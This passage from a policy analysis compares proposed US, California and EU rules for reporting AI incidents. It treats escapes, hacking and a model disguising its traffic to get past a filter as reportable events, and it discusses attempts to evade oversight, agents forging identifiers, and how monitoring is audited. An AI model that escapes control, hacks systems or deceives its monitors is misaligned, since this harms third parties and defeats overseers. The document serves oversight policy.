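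Outside Congress, GovAI made seven recommendations in September to improve the state and EU rules. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* proposes clearer definitions for Europe. LawAI has also drafted amendments to SB 53 in response to Executive Order N-9-26, which directed California agencies to recommend changes to the law.

### Should a report depend on harm?

SB 53 mostly requires a report only after someone has died or been injured. Harm is usually easy to recognise, and few incidents cause any, so developers file few reports and officials can read them all. But whether an escaped agent does damage depends partly on luck, and officials who hear about the escape only after the damage can't help prevent it.

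LawAI's first priority is therefore to list events that an engineer can observe. A developer would have to report any unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, any case of a model getting round its developer's controls, any cyberattack a model carries out by itself, and any disruption of critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach would fit at least two of these categories. LawAI would also lower the threshold from 50 casualties or $1 billion to any death, serious injury or substantial property damage from the same kinds of danger.

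The FRONTIER Act keeps SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control cause death or injury. It doesn't define "loss of control", so a cautious lawyer might apply the phrase to any model that leaves its test environment, while a less cautious one might apply it only to a model that nobody can shut down. The bill also keeps SB 53's wording on deception, so a company would still have to judge whether a deceptive model had made a catastrophe materially more likely.

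Moran's bill is the broadest. It covers attempts, even failed ones, to evade oversight or resist shutdown. It also covers dangerous capabilities that nobody has used yet, such as the ability to attack widely used software at unusual speed or scale. The bill would probably have covered the weaknesses in cryptography that companies reported informally in 2026.

A definition this broad could be a burden. An agent that tries a blocked web address might count as attempting to "circumvent safeguards", and a developer running many agents may see this every day. An office that received thousands of such reports could easily miss an important one. Legislators could reduce the problem by asking for individual reports of successful escapes and quarterly totals of failed attempts.

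The European rules have a different gap. The AI Act counts serious harm to property, but LawAI says "property" there seems to mean physical objects, so an attack that only reaches data may not qualify. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but did not report the RubyGems incident. LawAI wants the guidelines to confirm that attacks by a model count as well as attacks on one. It also wants the duty extended to other dangers in the Code of Practice, including loss of control and harmful manipulation.

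Any list will go out of date, so someone has to be able to change it. LawAI would write its categories into SB 53 and let Cal OES add more by regulation. Moran's bill also lets the Commerce Department add categories, but it first gives the department 180 days to decide which models the law covers. Such decisions can run late, as CISA's cyber reporting rule has by more than a year. LawAI's approach is safer because the duty would apply from the first day even if the agency did nothing.

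### Near misses

GovAI's first recommendation is to make near misses reportable. Wei and Heim go further and define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have, which includes near misses.

Moran's bill uses a narrower test. An event counts as a near miss only if serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented it. For example, if an agent tries to publish stolen passwords, the attempt is a near miss if a network failure stops it but not if the company's filter does, although the agent's behaviour might be reportable on other grounds. The federal guidance of October 2026 would count both cases as near misses.

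The narrow test has some merit, because a filter that catches a problem has worked as intended. But if the filter was the last of three safeguards and the other two failed, other developers would want to know. It also gives companies an incentive to credit their safeguards when they were just lucky.

LawAI proposes that California developers report near misses, along with anything else they believe bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. This duty would be clear to a company, because it would only have to report what it already thought was important, but the company would also have a reason not to write such opinions down. For Europe, LawAI would count a near miss when it shows a material increase in the systemic risk a model poses, which is close to the judgement about deception that LawAI itself criticises in SB 53.

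### Models that never leave the company

A reporting duty that applies only to products would not have covered most of what happened in 2026. Moran and Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". These limits could exclude an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

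GovAI recommends that reporting duties cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but only of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The official in charge can raise that threshold but not lower it, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. This restriction makes sense if the worry is that ordinary models will exceed the threshold as computing gets cheaper. It makes less sense if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less compute, which LawAI expects soon.

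LawAI proposes attaching the duty to the developer. Once a company has trained one model above the threshold, it would have to report qualifying incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including small ones and those still in training. Under this rule, OpenAI's duty to report the Hugging Face breach wouldn't depend on whether the model mainly responsible was trained with more than 10^26 operations, which nobody outside the company knows.

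LawAI suggests reading the EU AI Act to cover models that developers use only internally if those models have a foreseeable and substantial effect within the EU, but concedes that the Act may not support such a broad reading.

### Deadlines and contents

A short deadline helps officials respond, but a longer one gives the company time to find out what happened. Legislators can get most of both benefits by requiring a quick first report and a fuller one later. Moran's bill gives a company seven days to file a first report, which may be incomplete, and requires supplements as the company learns more. The FRONTIER Act gives companies 72 hours and lets them amend the report, but doesn't clearly require them to.

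The FRONTIER Act also requires little in the report: the date, why the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and anything later regulations add. Moran's bill requires the suspected cause and any safeguards that failed.

One objection to all such duties is that lawyers will fill the reports with boilerplate. This is likely to happen whenever a company has to summarise its approach to risk, as in SB 53's quarterly summaries, but specific questions are harder to answer vaguely. Charnock and colleagues propose 15 of these about models in internal use, covering their capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. The questions include whether the company has tried to make the model consistently fool its monitors, which uses of it are forbidden, and roughly how many employees have access.

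Benchmark scores are the weakest items on Charnock and colleagues' list. They would have companies report the scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, but they acknowledge that the best models may soon get nearly full marks on the suggested tests, so governments would learn less from the scores over time. A question about human review of training code should stay useful for longer.

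LawAI would replace SB 53's quarterly summaries with reports on each kind of catastrophic risk, whether or not the company had chosen to assess it. If a risk rose substantially above the level last reported, the company would have 24 hours to tell Cal OES.

### A worked example

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on 1 June 2027 an engineer finds that a research model that the company uses only internally has disguised its network traffic to get past a filter. It had internet access for an hour and harmed nobody. The model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose also that both House bills have passed as introduced and that their rules are in force.

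| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the event qualify? | Only as deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, if getting past the filter is "loss of control" | Yes, if Commerce has designated the model |
| Company's deadline | 16 June (15 days) | 9 a.m. on 4 June (72 hours) | 8 June (seven days) |
| Recipient | Cal OES | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general who opt in | Secretary of Commerce |
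| Contents | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, link to internal use | Date, reason it qualifies, link to internal use, anything regulations add | Description, date of discovery, known or suspected causes, failed safeguards, security implications |
| Notice to Congress | None | Yearly anonymised totals | Within 48 hours of receipt, if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm |

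Under SB 53 the company would probably not file an incident report. It could reasonably conclude that an hour online did not make a catastrophe materially more likely, even though disguising traffic may be deceptive. The incident might still appear in a quarterly summary if the company had assessed it.

The table overstates the number of reports, because the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on developers. The company would then have two federal deadlines and would meet both by writing to the Commerce Department.

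The 48-hour deadline applies to the Commerce Department, not the company. If the company reported an ongoing danger on 8 June, Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders and several committee chairs by 10 June. If the company had already shut the model down, the 48-hour deadline probably wouldn't apply. Congress would then hear within 30 days of any supplemental report, and the bill sets no deadline if the company never files one. According to Moran's press release, which Gladewater Mirror published, Congress would get 48-hour notice whenever there is evidence that a model can improve itself, but the bill requires an imminent or ongoing risk.

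The answer could also change if the model had escaped during a test of its hacking skills. Moran's bill excludes behaviour that a company elicited solely through a test designed to produce it, unless the model is in production use or the behaviour suggests the model would act similarly in production. The company would make that judgement first. The FRONTIER Act exempts tests only in its deception category, so a loss of control during a test would still count.

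### When looking less means reporting less

Under both House bills, the reporting deadline starts to run when the company knows, or has reason to believe, that an incident has happened. Suppose two developers each have 20 reportable escapes in a year. One reads enough of its logs to find 16 of them, and the other finds two. If both report what they find, the first looks eight times as dangerous, and the second has missed no deadline for the 18 escapes it didn't notice.

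LawAI's remedy is a separate duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company could be in breach even if it knew of nothing to report. "Reasonable" is vague, but an outside auditor could test it by attacking each developer's monitoring, as a METR researcher did at Anthropic, and comparing the weaknesses found.

The company also has to keep the evidence. GovAI wants rules that specify what data developers must preserve, and LawAI would require them to keep evidence of an incident for five years. A rule that applies only once someone has noticed an incident is too late if the company has already deleted the logs. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 90 days, it might never have found the visa applications that a model submitted in May. A preservation rule therefore also needs to set a minimum period for keeping ordinary logs, although storing them costs money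 and they may contain customers' private data.

Outsiders can report what the developer overlooks if they can tell whose agent was responsible. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to its developer. At RubyGems, agents left their developer's initials behind, but officials can't count on that happening every time. A misbehaving agent might also remove or forge an identifier, so attribution can't replace the developer's own records.

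Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers pay a deposit before joining a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. This would make leaving expensive, but someone would still have to check whether a company that reported little was acting in good faith.

### Auditors and investigators

An audit can check whether a company follows its own rules or whether those rules are good enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer, with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, would have to hire an auditor every year to check that it was following its published safety framework. Developers with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether the framework was adequate.

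The verifier would report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften the findings first. It would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. But the company would choose and pay the verifier, which could be sued only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Experts may need some protection before they will take such work, but this much protection would remove a strong reason to be careful. The bill relies on licensing instead, and the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that missed serious problems.

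Government staff could do the checking. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department. Legisletter's *S. 2938* reports that the department would have 90 days to set up the programme and that companies that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing whether to let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

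In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that included mandatory risk assessments and outside evaluators based inside the laboratories. An evaluator who works in the building could hear about a near miss before anyone had written it up. But they might also come to see problems the way the company's staff do, so rotating evaluators between companies would help.

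Unlike scheduled audits, investigations look for the cause of a specific failure. GovAI recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, followed by official checks that the company has made the fixes it promised. LawAI proposes letting Cal OES compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved with help from outside experts, and publish its findings.

The two House bills are weaker here. Moran's bill lets Commerce issue subpoenas, but mainly to determine whether a company has obeyed the reporting law. The FRONTIER Act provides no subpoena power for incidents. After an incident, the official in charge could order a very large developer to undergo an extra assessment and could read the supporting documents, but would have no such power over a smaller developer.

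All of this depends on having enough staff. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules, license the verifiers and read the incident reports. The bill appropriates no money for this work, and the fees it authorises cover only the register of developers. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, so the post could be as vulnerable to political shifts in Washington as the CAISI director's job has been. Kolt and colleagues argued in 2024 that a reporting regime should come with government resources, and CAISI's shortage of money supports their argument.

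### Safe harbour

A company that reports its own failure may give prosecutors evidence against itself. The US Constitution's privilege against self-incrimination protects people, not companies, so any protection for a developer has to come from a statute or from officials' restraint.

Other bills would make the problem worse. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a proposal to make developers criminally and civilly liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or had reason to know, that their agents could hack. Moran's bill would require a report on a model's hacking skills, and that report would prove that the developer knew.

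Under Moran's bill, nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it in a civil, criminal or administrative case. The protection covers the report and anything the company wrote solely to prepare it, but not the original logs. A victim could still sue using records from its own servers, and Commerce could use a report to respond to a danger or to punish a company for reporting late. So a company loses little by reporting, but it can still be held responsible for the incident. Aviation's protection for pilots works similarly.

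One clause in the bill goes too far by barring federal, state and local governments from using the information to "regulate" the company that supplied it. An exception for threats to national security or public safety would cover emergencies. But if several reports revealed the same weak safeguard, a regulator that then required a better one might have to prove that it got the idea elsewhere. Learning which safeguards need improving is one of the main reasons to collect reports.

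GovAI recommends only piloting safe harbour arrangements, which is sensible because they have little track record in AI. For Europe, LawAI suggests that the AI Office could start by issuing guidance that it will treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring them instead of fining them. This would need no new legislation, but companies would have to trust that the policy would last.

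A safe harbour can also weaken companies' incentive to look less for incidents, if it protects only those that report on time. A company that is worried an old incident might come out later would then have a reason to search for it now. Protecting late reports would remove that reason, and victims would have good cause to object.

### Who else sees the reports

SB 53 doesn't let officials pass incident reports to other developers whose models might fail in the same way. LawAI proposes letting Cal OES send those developers confidential alerts, share reports with other states that keep them equally confidential, and quickly publish urgent findings in anonymised form. GovAI also wants rules to ensure that the whole industry learns from incidents.

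Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the developers that have already agreed, through the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and worrying capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute. It is unclear how much they use this private channel. A government alert could also reach developers outside the agreement.

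Neither House bill would have helped Australia, because neither requires a developer to tell a foreign government, or anyone else, that the developer's agents have entered their systems. The EU's AI Act allows European officials to share some information with American ones, and OpenAI has called for common global standards, but a direct duty to notify the victim would be simpler and faster.

Wider sharing increases the risk of leaks. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of a company's safeguards could help attackers, or even a misaligned model, bypass them. They also worry that if a company revealed it was shifting computing power towards automated research, its competitors might rush to do the same. They would limit public reports to broad summaries and give the details to regulators and trusted assessors through secure channels.

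Government channels are not always secure, as the theft of State Department emails showed. Officials can limit the damage from a breach by collecting only what they need. For example, they can learn that an agent escaped through a flaw in a particular program without having a working copy of the attack. The law should also protect what they collect. Moran's bill exempts incident reports from public records requests. The FRONTIER Act exempts verifiers' assessments but has no such clause for incident reports, which would have to rely on general exemptions such as the one for trade secrets.

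Too much secrecy is also a problem. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked the government and companies to tell the public more about incidents and about how well safeguards work (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Publishing anonymised findings would meet part of this request.

### State laws and the new Congress

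The hardest dispute in Congress is whether a federal duty should replace the state ones. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors want to avoid having different rules in different states. That is a reasonable aim for reporting, because a company should not have to write four versions of the same account during an emergency.

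The industry's main figure for the cost of state laws is of little use in judging the cost of a reporting duty. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by a trade group's economist that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, based on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind. States enacted 131 in 2025, and only California, New York and Illinois have frontier reporting laws.

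States also fear losing laws that work before they know whether a federal law would work. The federal government has already discouraged one state, Utah, from acting. In 2026, Utah considered a bill that would have required incident reports within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a state House committee without dissent, then failed in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it.

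Trahan's planned revision, outlined on 19 November, would let stricter state laws stand, but companies might still have to file several reports. A single federal form that states also accepted would solve most of that problem. The bill already lets state attorneys general opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations, so states could have stayed informed even under the original version.

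None of these bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. By late November Trahan had not released the revised text. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has been in committee since September 2025. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that its sponsors asked for a vote this September, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when the new members take their seats in January will have to be reintroduced.

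The midterm elections made a reporting law more likely, but not certain. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Reuters reports that Trump said in September that existing powers were already adequate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

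Moran separated reporting from the larger disputes because he thought a stand-alone bill might attract more support from both parties, according to PYMNTS. His bill would leave state reporting laws in place, so it avoids the question that now divides the FRONTIER Act's sponsors. He will also co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety that plans to respond quickly to incidents, using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies.
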